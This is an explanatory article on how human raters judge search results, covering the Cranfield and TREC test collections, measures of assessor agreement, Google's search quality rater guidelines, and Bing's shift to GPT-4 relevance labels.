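# Human raters and red teams in judging search engines and generative AI

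## Judging search results by hand, 1960s to 2000s

In computing, human evaluation means having people read and grade a system's output. Librarians and engineers began doing this for search systems in the 1950s, and developers of chatbots and other generative AI later adopted it. Most evaluators are raters, who are paid to grade a sample of outputs against written guidelines. For answers in fields such as medicine, law, biology and computer security, developers also use domain experts, who are trained in the field, and red teams, who deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail or do harm. Research on search engines produced the basic methods and several decades of evidence about how reliable they are.

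Evaluating search requires human judges because the quality of a result depends on what the searcher wanted. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) gives the example of a person who types "nuclear waste dumping" into the search engine of an academic repository. That person probably wants several detailed documents from reputable sources, but the system receives only three words. A program can count how often those words occur in a document, but somebody has to read the document to decide whether it meets the need. A relevance judgement is a label that records whether, or how well, a document meets a searcher's need. A label that researchers accept as correct is called a gold label, and ideally it comes from the person who had the need. Such labels are hard to collect in bulk, so most evaluations use somebody else's judgement, and much of the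 research since has tried to establish how much harm this substitution does.

### Cranfield and the answer key

Problems with substitute judges appeared almost immediately. In the early 1950s, two groups that had each built a library cataloguing system tested their systems on 15,000 catalogue entries and 98 requests. Each group made its own relevance judgements, which differed considerably because the groups interpreted the requests differently and one was more liberal about what counted as relevant. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran a series of indexing experiments at Cranfield in England, concluded that a test needed one central set of judgements.

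Cleverdon's first large test, with 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions, avoided the problem. He designed each question to retrieve one particular paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. For the second test, in the early 1960s, he cut the collection to 1,400 documents and put the effort into judging. Sanderson recounts that Cleverdon took around 200 recent research papers and asked their authors to write a question summarising the problem each paper addressed. The authors then rated every reference in their own paper for relevance to that question, on a scale of 1 to 5. The titles, author names and abstracts of these references became the documents. Cleverdon's students checked every document against all 221 questions, about 309,000 pairs, and went back to the authors with anything further that looked relevant.

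The product was a test collection, a fixed set of documents, search needs and relevance judgements. Anybody with a new search method can run it on the same documents and score it against the existing judgements, without collecting new ones. This reuse depends on some strong assumptions, which Soboroff (2024) lists in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Documents and needs stay fixed, relevance means being on topic, and a document's relevance does not depend on what the reader has already seen. The judgements also have to represent the people who will use the system, which is a strong assumption when they are one person's opinion.

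### TREC and pooling

Checking every document against every question works for 1,400 abstracts, but by the mid-1970s commercial services were routinely searching hundreds of thousands of documents, and research collections were far smaller. In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a method they called pooling, in which several independent searches are run for each search need and people judge only the documents those searches find. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, put the idea to full use. Donna Harman and her colleagues at NIST saw that research groups would supply the independent searches for free in return for the documents and the search needs.

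In TREC's classic form, NIST sends participating groups the documents and 50 "topics", which describe a need at more length than a query would. One topic is titled "hubble telescope achievements", with a note that excludes documents discussing only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. Each group runs its system and returns a ranked list for every topic. NIST merges the top 100 documents from each list into a pool and removes duplicates. It then sorts the pool by document number, which hides how many systems found each document and how high they ranked it. A paid assessor (the term for a rater in research test collections) reads the whole pool for a topic and labels each document. The assessor is generally the person who wrote the topic, which brings the labels close to gold. Assessors label a document relevant if they would use anything in it when writing a report on the subject. Documents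 outside the pool count as not relevant.

Judging search results by hand takes considerable labour. Over the first eight years of TREC's main task, assessors read an average of 1,464 documents per topic, or about 73,000 a year. At two judgements a minute, that takes just over 75 working days. In the eighth year, according to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), 129 systems took part, and judging more than 86,000 pooled documents took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or some 17 cents a label. Soboroff, who works at NIST, says that a typical task in more recent years occupies six contractors for two to four weeks, and that NIST has to train and monitor them.

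Pooling misses some relevant documents. When Harman had assessors check ranks 101 to 200, they found 11% more relevant documents in one year's collection and 21% more in the next. These omissions matter mainly if they lower the score of a system that did not contribute to the pool. Justin Zobel tested this by deleting from the answer key the relevant documents that only one system had found, then rescoring that system as a newcomer. The rankings changed little. Stefan Büttcher and others later ran a harsher test, deleting the relevant documents that only searches with human help had found, and those searches then ranked somewhat differently. Sanderson could find only one published case of a system that would have scored badly just because the pool lacked its documents. That pool favoured documents containing words from the topic's title, and the system had found relevant documents without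 those words.

### How often assessors agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of documents to which two people give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the other, since two assessors who both call nearly everything irrelevant will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

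kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors label 100 documents. They agree that 40 are relevant and 40 are not, and they split on the other 20, with each assessor marking a different 10 as relevant. Each has marked 50 documents relevant. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on "relevant" 25% of the time and on "not relevant" another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

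Suppose instead that they both call 5 documents relevant and 85 not relevant, and disagree on the remaining 10, with each calling 5 of those relevant. Each has then marked 10 documents relevant, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Raw agreement has risen to 0.90, but kappa has fallen to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Both relevant | Both not relevant | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
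|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

Search data look much more like the lower row. In the TREC-Robust collection of 2004, assessors marked only about 6% of roughly 311,000 judged documents as relevant. With such data, two assessors may agree on 90% of all documents yet disagree on most of those that either one marked relevant. In the lower row, the assessors marked 15 documents relevant between them but agreed on only 5 of these.

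Measured this way, agreement on relevance is modest. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) collect the figures in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* to compare machine labels with them. They calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors who labelled the same TREC documents. Another team had people re-judge 120 TREC-Robust documents and obtained 0.58 from workers in a supervised laboratory and between 0.24 and 0.52 from crowd workers, who take small paid tasks online. On OHSUMED, a collection of medical literature, the figure is 0.41. By a common rule of thumb, given in the Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance*, a kappa below 0.67 is a dubious basis for an evaluation. The same textbook page puts TREC's agreement between 0.67 and 0.8, which is higher than any of these measurements.

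People also disagree with themselves. In a 2013 experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document for a second time repeated their own first label only 52% of the time. This figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, and it probably understates the consistency of professional assessors. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) checked TREC's own assessors using near-identical documents, which end up in the pools because news agencies re-issue stories and websites copy one another. Among pairs where the assessor had marked at least one copy relevant, the other was marked not relevant in 15% to 19% of cases. Counting differences across three grades raised the rate in the largest collection from 19% to 24%. The time between judgements seems to matter, since in one web collection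 about 460 other documents lay between the copies that an assessor labelled inconsistently, compared with about 210 for the consistent pairs.

Some of the disagreement between assessors is error, but much of it is not. Harr Chen and David Karger treated two assessors' conflicting labels for the same TREC topics as two legitimate readings of the request. They showed that a search engine that deliberately varied its results would satisfy at least one of the assessors more often. On this view, an answer key records one defensible opinion among several, and evaluators need to find out whether another opinion would have led to a different verdict on the systems.

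### Why rankings hold when labels do not

Researchers mostly use a test collection to decide which of several systems is best, so the natural check is to score the same systems with two assessors' labels and compare the resulting rankings. Kendall's tau measures how often the two rankings put the same system ahead in each possible pair. With no ties, tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the rankings order differently, so identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With ten systems, there are 45 pairs. If two neighbours change places, one pair differs and tau is 0.96. If the top and bottom systems change places, 17 pairs differ and tau is 0.24.

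In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton ran an early test of whether the ranking of search engines depends on who labels the results. They collected labels from the people who had written 48 queries and from independent subject experts, and found that three configurations of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever labels they used. This was weak evidence, because three configurations give only three pairs to compare. Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran a larger test, which she presented in 1998 and published in full as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

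Voorhees used data from TREC's fourth year, with 14 assessors in all, according to NIST. For each topic, two more people judged up to 200 of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 of the others. The three people's labels differed widely. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents that all the assessors being compared marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which compares her assessors with students, reports that overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. If one assessor's labels are treated as correct and another's as a search result, the second assessor found only 53% to 70% of the relevant documents.

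Each of the 48 topics had three opinions, so choosing one per topic allows 3 to the power of 48 possible answer keys, about 8 × 10²². Voorhees scored the systems under many of these combinations. She also tried a strict key, which counted a document as relevant only if all the assessors did, and a generous one, which required only one assessor. The systems' scores varied a good deal, but their order barely changed. NIST gives the mean tau as 0.938, which means that about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems were in a different order. Later papers quote slightly lower values from her study, such as 0.90 in Faggioli and colleagues, which would still mean that only one pair in twenty changed places.

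Averaging explains much of the result. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic, so the gaps between systems stay roughly the same. An assessor's taste may also favour system A on one topic and system B on the next, but these effects largely cancel over many topics. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.03 points, and changing the assessor typically shifts the gap on any one topic by 0.10 in a random direction. Over 50 topics, the average gap typically shifts by about 0.10 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.014, and A stays ahead roughly 98 times in 100. With only 10 topics, the order would flip about one time in six.

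The second cause Lesk and Salton found was that their assessors disagreed mainly about documents far down the lists. Documents at the top tended to resemble the query closely and were easier to judge. Most scoring formulas also give the top of the list the most weight. Sanderson and Voorhees both later confirmed on TREC data that assessors agree more about documents near the top.

The same reasoning shows where the result should break down. Systems can swap places when their scores are close or when they are compared on only a handful of topics. A more serious failure occurs when the assessors' differences all push in one direction, because averaging over more topics does not remove a shared preference. The labels must also bear some relation to relevance. In 2001 Soboroff, surprised by how little the choice of assessor mattered, replaced the assessors with random picks from the pool, and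 the best systems looked like the worst. Random labels reward a system for returning what most other systems return, while the best systems find relevant documents that the rest miss.

A recent repetition supports both the finding and the warning. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) used a widely used TREC collection from 2019, which had 43 short queries, no written descriptions of the needs behind them, and four grades of relevance. Eight academic search researchers re-judged it, two per query. Their kappa against the original labels was between 0.11 and 0.19 on four grades, and about 0.3 when the grades were collapsed into two. Tau between the old and new system rankings was still 0.88 to 0.90, but some systems dropped well down the ranking, most visibly among those built on large language models or trained to imitate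 them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of labels have fitted such systems to the original assessors' reading of the queries. If so, the assessors' quirks no longer affect all systems equally, and the assumption that they cancel out weakens as a collection ages.

### Judges who know the field

In most of these experiments, any of the assessors could plausibly have judged the material. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) examined what happens when that is not the case, comparing three kinds of judge on a TREC task about searching within an organisation. "Gold" judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, and "silver" judges were experts who had not. "Bronze" judges were not experts and had not written the topics, but as participants in the TREC track they were hardly careless.

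Agreement between the three groups was low, as usual. The system rankings also showed small but consistent differences. According to Sanderson, systems ranked similarly under gold and silver labels but differently under bronze labels. An evaluator therefore loses little by replacing the person who wrote the topic with another expert, but takes a larger risk by replacing the expert with an intelligent outsider. The consistency of the differences is worrying because it suggests that the outsiders share a bias, which adding more topics would not remove. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to stand in for experts.

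Outsiders can misjudge results by answering a different question from the one the searcher asked. Parry and colleagues re-judged the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and wanted only the specific types linked to the condition, and so found almost nothing in the pool relevant. Their agreement was close to chance. Assessors generally agreed less on legal and medical queries than on others, although agreement was almost as low for a query asking whether an airport is in central Paris.

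TREC's Legal track simulated a stage of civil litigation in which one side must hand over every document that bears on the case, and reviewers must search a large archive to find them. For each request, a "topic authority", standing in for the lawyer responsible for the case, decided what counted as relevant, so evaluators could compute an error rate by comparing the reviewers' labels with the authority's. Scholer and colleagues point out that this still compares two people's judgments, and that the authority's own idea of relevance probably shifts over time.

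It is less clear whether the reviewers needed legal training. Wang, in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, gave documents from the Legal track to four law students and four library science students, with the same guidelines and minimal training. On relevant documents, the two groups were equally accurate on average when compared with the official labels. The sample was small, and law students have less experience than practising litigators. Still, the result fits a division of labour in which an expert defines relevance and careful people without the expert's training apply the definition. Commercial search engines came to depend on a similar arrangement, with long written guidelines replacing the expert.

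## How Google's search quality raters work

Google's search quality raters are contractors who grade search results against a long manual that anyone can download. About 16,000 people did this work in November 2023, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a public overview of the programme. Unlike most TREC assessors, raters did not write the queries themselves, so they have to work out what the searcher wanted.

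### One task from start to finish

Suppose Google's engineers want to know whether a change to the ranking formula improves the results. They draw a sample of searches that suits the change, perhaps a few hundred, and assign it to a group of raters. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, describes the "side-by-side" test that follows. For each search, the raters see one page of results from the current version of Google and another from the proposed version, and say which they prefer and why.

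Raters also open the pages in the results and grade them on two scales. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, whatever the query, and Needs Met measures how useful the result is for the query. Each task specifies a language and a place, and raters have to judge on behalf of the people who live there, setting aside their own tastes, religion and politics. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, described the difficulty when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company in 2023. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* quotes him as saying that every user has an intent "which you can only hope to guess".

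Google turns the grades into a score called information satisfaction, or IS. According to Nayak's testimony, as described in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into one figure between 0 and 100. One version of the score covers the top five results. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) lists their weights as 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, so the first result counts five times as much as the fifth.

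Suppose a query's score is the weighted average of its five results' scores, and a new formula swaps the top two, putting a result worth 90 points above one worth 50. The query's score rises by 40 × (1 − 0.50) / 2.28, or nearly 9 points. If the swap affects one query in a hundred, the score for the whole set rises by about 0.09 points. Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. Because these effects are so small, it makes sense to test a change on searches it is likely to affect.

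Google also keeps large standing sets of queries, and Nayak gave 15,000 as an example of their size. Raters have already graded most of the results for these queries. An experiment that only reorders graded results needs no new ratings, and if it brings up new pages, Google sends only those to the raters. Google can reuse the standing sets like a TREC collection, but it can also add missing ratings as they are needed.

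Google does not launch a change on the strength of rater scores alone. It also runs live experiments without raters, giving the new version to a small share of users, usually 0.1% or less at first. Engineers record what these users click, how long they take and how often they give up. Data scientists, product managers and engineers then review all the evidence and decide whether to launch the change. According to Sullivan, Google ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments in 2019, and made more than 3,600 improvements. For 2023, Rijo gives 719,326 tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 4,781 launches, or about 150 tests for every launch.

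### Why a rating does not move a site

The January 2025 edition of Google's manual for raters, *General Guidelines* (2025), states that no single rating can move a page up or down in the results. Google's reason is that the index is too large to grade by hand. Nayak put it at "maybe" 400 billion documents in 2020. If 16,000 people worked full time and graded a page every minute, they would need about 200 years to finish, and many pages would have changed by then.

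Ratings affect rankings indirectly, because Google also uses them as examples of good and bad results. Google trains several of its ranking models first on users' behaviour, then adjusts them using raters' scores. According to an exhibit published by the US Department of Justice, for most ranking signals Google fits a formula to data that include raters' labels. A page that no rater has seen can therefore rise or fall in the rankings because it resembles pages that raters liked or disliked. The raters' manual still does not describe the formula, as John Mueller of Google told website owners in May 2026 in remarks quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

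Google has far more data from clicks than from raters. An internal presentation summarised by Search Engine Land compared about one million ratings with about 100 billion clicks. In one example, Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low for searches beginning with "dr". The standing set of 15,000 queries contained a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million. But the presentation warned that showing people whatever they want to click would promote low-quality clickbait. A person with chest pain, for example, may well click on a page that promises a simple home cure. Raters are used partly to judge the quality of the pages people click on.

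Using the same kind of ratings to train and test a system risks what Oard called "teaching to the test". Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, had measured a lead of about 3.9 IS points for Google over Microsoft's Bing. Oard, testifying for the government, argued that this figure overstated the lead because Google tunes its ranking on IS ratings and Bing does not. He also objected that Google's raters judge results as they appear on a phone, and he cited a 2020 Google document that called the two engines comparable on desktop computers. His slides do not establish how much of the gap each problem explains. The first objection resembles the suspicion of Parry and colleagues that years of development had fitted some systems to one group of assessors. If raters share a mistaken preference, the ranking models can learn it, and raters will then score the result as an improvement.

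### Page Quality and the signs of expertise

To grade Page Quality, a rater first works out the page's purpose. A page gets the bottom grade, Lowest, if its purpose is harmful or deceptive, or if the page itself is harmful, untrustworthy or spam. The grade for any other page depends on how well it achieves its purpose, so a joke page can score as well as an encyclopedia article. A High page achieves a helpful purpose well, and a Highest page does so very well. A Medium page has nothing that makes it especially good or bad, or has strong points offset by mild faults. A Low page may have been meant to help but lacks something important. Raters can also choose half-steps between these grades, which makes nine grades in total.

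Much of the grade depends on the main content, the part that directly serves the page's purpose. Google asks raters to spend a few minutes on it and judge the effort, originality and skill that went into it, as well as its accuracy if the page is informational. Raters should also play the game if the page is an online game, and test the basket by adding a product if the page sells something.

The rater then finds out who is behind the page. Google requires this research for every Page Quality task and explains how to do it with a search engine. For example, a search for "ibm -site:ibm.com" finds pages that mention IBM outside the company's own website. If a site's description of itself conflicts with what reputable outsiders write about it, the rater should believe the outsiders. In one of the manual's examples, a shop selling children's climbing frames looks respectable, but the rater finds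 a news report of fraud and reviews from customers who paid and received nothing.

Google groups the qualities it wants raters to look for under the abbreviation E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review.
- Expertise is the knowledge or skill that the topic requires. An electrician has it for advice on rewiring a house.
- Authoritativeness means being a recognised source on the topic, as a government's passport office is for renewing a passport.
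- Trust is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters most, and raters use the other three partly as evidence of it. The manual's example is a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the scammer is an expert at running scams.

How much trust a page needs depends on its topic. Google applies its highest standards to "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters can ask whether a careful person would consult an expert to avoid harm, and whether even a small error could hurt somebody. If most people would be happy to ask a friend, the topic is probably not YMYL. When to go to the emergency room is clearly a YMYL topic, how often to replace a toothbrush might be, and how often to wash jeans is not.

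The standard also depends on what a page offers. People with liver cancer who describe in a forum how they cope with treatment have relevant experience, and their page can earn a good grade if it is safe and consistent with expert opinion. A page comparing treatments and life expectancies needs to come from an expert.

### Needs Met

Needs Met grades how well a result fits the search, so even an excellent page can score poorly. The rater first decides what the person probably wanted, using the query and, where it matters, the person's location. Someone in London who types "coffee shops" probably wants one nearby. "Mercury" could mean the planet or the chemical element, and a good result for either meaning can score well. Google's 2023 overview lists the following grades.

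| Grade | When raters use it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query clearly seeks one specific result, and this is that result |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful only for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | Useless to all or almost all users |

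If someone in California searches for "batman", a page about the Turkish city of that name fails, however good it is. Raters also consider whether a result is up to date and, when the person wants information, whether it is accurate and trustworthy, so the two scales overlap, but a high grade on one does not guarantee a high grade on the other.

### A medical query on both scales

Google gives "what are the symptoms of a heart attack?" as an example of a search made at a critical moment. The manual also lists the topic among those where even mild inaccuracies could affect someone's health, so it is clearly YMYL and the strictest Page Quality standards apply. The person wants to know the symptoms, quite possibly because they or someone near them has chest pain. No single page is the one they must be looking for, so a result can't earn the top Needs Met grade, Fully Meets, and can get at most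 Highly Meets.

Applied to four invented results, the definitions would lead to grades like these.

| Result | Page Quality | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| A leading hospital's page listing the symptoms and when to call an ambulance | Highest | Highly Meets |
| The same hospital's page about recovering from heart surgery | Highest | Slightly Meets or Fails to Meet |
| A forum where survivors describe how their heart attacks felt, in line with medical advice | Medium to High | Slightly or Moderately Meets |
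| An unknown site advising people with chest pain to take a herbal remedy and wait a day | Lowest | Fails to Meet |

For the first page, the rater would look up the hospital and find what other medical institutions and the press write about it. The manual illustrates this research with the Cleveland Clinic and concludes from its standing among US hospitals that users can trust its medical information. In a similar example from the Google overview, a page about seasonal flu gets the Highest rating because it is on a medical website with an excellent reputation for such information.

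The fourth page is easy to grade for another reason. Google's Lowest rating covers health advice that contradicts well-established expert consensus and could keep somebody from life-saving treatment, and a rater without a medical degree can find out that doctors tell people with these symptoms to seek help at once. The forum is the hardest to grade, and two careful raters could easily disagree about it. The people posting there have real experience, but somebody with chest pain needs a reliable list of symptoms more than other people's stories.

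### What a lay rater catches and misses

None of these grades required the rater to know any cardiology. Google hires raters for their familiarity with a language and a place, and asks them to consult experts' published views on everything else. A lay person cannot judge whether the medicine is right, so raters instead check who wrote the page, what specialists think of that source, and whether its main claims agree with other reliable sources.

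This works well against the cruder dangers of the web. A rater who follows the manual should catch a page that recommends lemons as a cure for cancer, a salesman who pretends to be a doctor, or an invented author with a computer-generated portrait. Google also warns raters not to trust a page too much because of who published it. Harmful content can appear on government and university websites too, and any page that contains it should get the Lowest rating.

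That rule only helps if the rater notices the problem. Suppose the hospital's page omits a symptom that is common in some patients, or gives advice that cardiologists abandoned a year ago. The author is qualified, the hospital has an excellent reputation, and most of the text agrees with other reputable pages, some of which may contain the same outdated advice. A cardiologist might spot the error in seconds, but a lay rater would have to check each claim against recent medical sources, and Google asks for such research only "to the extent the task time allows".

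Raters can also underrate a good source. A retired specialist with a small, plain website may give better advice than a famous institution but have little reputation that a rater can find. Google tells raters that a lack of reputation is not in itself a sign of poor quality for a small site. It also tells them to pay extra attention to everything else when the topic is YMYL, which is hard for a lay person to do well in a specialist field.

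Google's staff knew of such limits. In a 2018 internal document that Oard showed the court, they warned that "raters may not understand technical queries" and could not accurately judge how popular anything was. In another, from 2021, they noted that raters sometimes undervalue fresh results because they don't realize how recent the searcher's interest is. Oard was selecting evidence for one side, but Google's employees wrote these documents for colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate.

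This matters less when Google uses the ratings to compare two versions of its search engine, because an error that a rater misses on one page affects both versions equally if they rank that page in the same place. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out, as they did at TREC. Ratings could mislead Google if a change consistently promotes pages that look expert over pages that are correct, because most lay raters would misjudge such pages in the same direction. The "bronze" judges in the study by Bailey and colleagues seem to have shared a milder bias of this kind. Google's overview describes the test that raters must pass but gives no figures for how often their grades match those of physicians or other specialists.

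Proxy signs of expertise are still a sensible compromise for a search engine, because no company could hire enough cardiologists, tax lawyers and electricians to grade millions of sample searches in more than 80 languages. Readers can also compare the several named sources on the results page. The ratings are best read as measuring whether Google finds trustworthy sources, which is weaker than measuring whether what those sources say is true.

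### Who the raters are

The workforce has grown with the number of tests. Sullivan put it at more than 10,000 people in 2020. By late 2023 there were 16,000 raters, with about 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Outside companies employ all of them, and Google notes that the numbers vary with its needs. Microsoft's Bing has used crowd workers for similar labelling.

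Cyrus Shepard, who advises businesses on how to rank higher in Google, took one of these jobs to see what it was like and described it in *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*. By his account, applicants need little more than a secondary education, a computer and the right language skills, but must then take a series of tests based on the manual. Shepard failed when he tried them without studying, then passed after about two weeks of intermittent study with practice tests and other training material. He reports that many applicants never pass. The work was part-time, paid around $15 an hour in the United States and came with almost no benefits. He had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so his account leaves out the rating tools and the details of individual tasks.

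Shepard's job as a rater ended when Google dropped Appen, the contractor that employed him. He says that, to his knowledge, no raters then remained in North America. He could not know this for certain, but if he was right, the regional figures from 2023, which Rijo was still using in October 2026, soon went out of date.

His experience also shows that the programme's tests select applicants who have mastered Google's definitions. Passing the tests does not make a rater able to assess a drug dosage or a tax strategy, and few physicians or lawyers are likely to apply for work that pays about $15 an hour.

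### From leaked manual to AI Overviews

Google at first kept the manual secret. According to Rijo, copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012. Google published a 43-page abridged version in 2013 and the full text, then 160 pages, in November 2015. Publication let outsiders see what the company meant by quality, but also gave website owners a list of signs of expertise they might display or fake.

Google's revisions to the guidelines reflect the problems it was having with the web. In 2017, it added examples of hoaxes and misleading pages. In 2018, it built much of the guidance on quality around expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and it added experience to those criteria in December 2022. Google says it also looks for concepts that raters find especially hard, and that in 2020 it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful result.

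The January 2025 edition dealt with mass-produced text. The manual grew from 170 pages to 181, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), and defined generative AI for the first time. Raters should now give the Lowest rating to sites that use AI or any other method to produce many pages with little effort and little value to visitors. A single page should also get this rating if almost all its main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value. Raters don't have to prove how a site made its pages if they strongly suspect it after looking at several of them.

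Google does not treat the use of AI as a fault in itself, and it cites original artwork made with AI tools as work that may take considerable effort. But effort is another quality that raters have to infer from signs. Some are obvious, such as the errors in a sample article in the manual on the praying mantis, which begins calling the insects "praying mollies" halfway through and denies that poisonous snakes exist. Raters can also look for stock phrases that a chatbot has left in the text. Competent AI writing contains fewer such slips, so raters increasingly have to ask whether a page adds anything to what is already online, which is hard to judge in a specialist field without knowing the subject.

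Google again emphasized effort in October 2026, when it added a description of raters' training to its advice for website owners. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the new text, which counts large amounts of AI-generated writing without human oversight as little or no effort. Crediting other sources does not make up for a lack of original work.

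The manual itself still had no 2026 edition at that point. According to Rijo, the current edition dates from 11 September 2025 and runs to 182 pages. It revised the definitions of YMYL topics and added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google called the update minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

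AI Overviews weaken the method raters rely on for specialist subjects, because the summary has no human author whose qualifications they can look up. Raters can check the reputation of the websites it links to, but a summary can misstate a reliable source, for example by leaving out the condition under which a treatment is safe. To find such an error, a rater has to read the source, understand it and compare it with the summary. Contractors who rate chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT face the same task.

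## Bing hands routine labelling to a language model

Microsoft's search engine Bing needs relevance labels in many languages and markets, and for years relied heavily on crowd workers to produce them. The company screened their work, but mistakes, biases and deliberate cheating still got through. From late 2022, a large language model produced labels for most of Bing's offline metrics, which engineers compute from stored searches without live users. Expert human labellers kept working alongside it. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft described the change in a paper first released in 2023. Researchers call a model that grades outputs in place of a person an LLM judge.

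### Searchers supply the gold labels

Under Microsoft's older method, staff studied searchers through interviews, user studies and clicks, and wrote guidelines based on what they learned. Trusted workers labelled examples according to the guidelines, and the company checked crowd workers' labels against those examples. Crowd workers could still misunderstand what searchers wanted. For instance, someone who types the name of a website usually wants to go to that site. If crowd workers don't realise this, the search engine gets no credit for putting the site first, and buying more labels from the same workers repeats the mistake.

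For the new method, Microsoft collected labels from the searchers themselves. Most were employees and contractors doing their normal work, and some were members of the public. They marked at least two results as good, neutral or bad, during or soon after the search, while they could see the whole results page. Microsoft stored these marks with the query, a description of what the person wanted, and details such as the place and date. Staff could review the marks before adding them to the collection.

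Two results with different marks form a preference pair, in which one result should score higher than the other. The collection held about 2.5 million pairs from about fifty countries, in about ten languages. Microsoft could give the same pairs to a crowd worker, an engineer or a model and count how often each put the preferred result first. Without the searchers' marks, Microsoft could not have told which was wrong when a model and a crowd worker disagreed.

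Microsoft then tried different models and prompts (the written instructions a model receives). It kept the combination whose labels best matched the searchers' judgments and used it to label results in bulk.

### Cost, speed and accuracy

Thomas and colleagues compared four sources of labels, taking typical crowd workers as the baseline.

| Source of labels | Accuracy | Cost | Throughput | Waiting time |
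|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 | hours |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 | hours to days |
| Employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 | hours to days |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times | minutes to hours |

The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on search metrics, and the best crowd workers had special training and close supervision. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was more accurate than either group. If a typical crowd label cost 10 cents, $10,000 would buy 100,000 crowd labels, 12,500 employee labels or 2 million GPT-4 labels. Employees would need a thousand times as long as GPT-4 to produce the same number of labels.

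Microsoft did not publish the baseline accuracy, so the percentages do not show how often anybody was right. If typical crowd workers had put the preferred result first in 60% of pairs, employees would have done so in about 74% and GPT-4 in about 77%. Microsoft had also picked the prompt for its agreement with searchers, which gives the model some advantage in a test against searchers' labels. That advantage might matter for GPT-4's lead of a few points over employees, but it hardly affects the comparison with typical crowd workers, whom the model mostly replaced.

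With more labels, Bing could detect smaller improvements, and faster results let engineers try more ideas. When Microsoft retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels and changed nothing else, the system improved in one step by as much as it normally did in about six months. Using the labels for both training and testing carries the danger that Oard described at Google. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged this risk but argued that the model still agreed with real searchers more closely than other labellers did. Microsoft could check this only because it had the searchers' own labels.

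The image-sharing site Pinterest adopted LLM labels for similar reasons. According to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), human labels had been so scarce and expensive that the company's experiments could detect only large changes in overall relevance and could not show whether a new ranking model helped some kinds of search more than others.

### How much depends on the prompt

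Microsoft's experiments on its own data were private, so Thomas and colleagues ran a public one on the news and government documents of TREC-Robust, whose labels are close to gold-standard. They drew 1,000 documents from each of the grades "highly relevant", "relevant" and "not relevant", and merged the first two when comparing GPT-4's labels with the assessors'.

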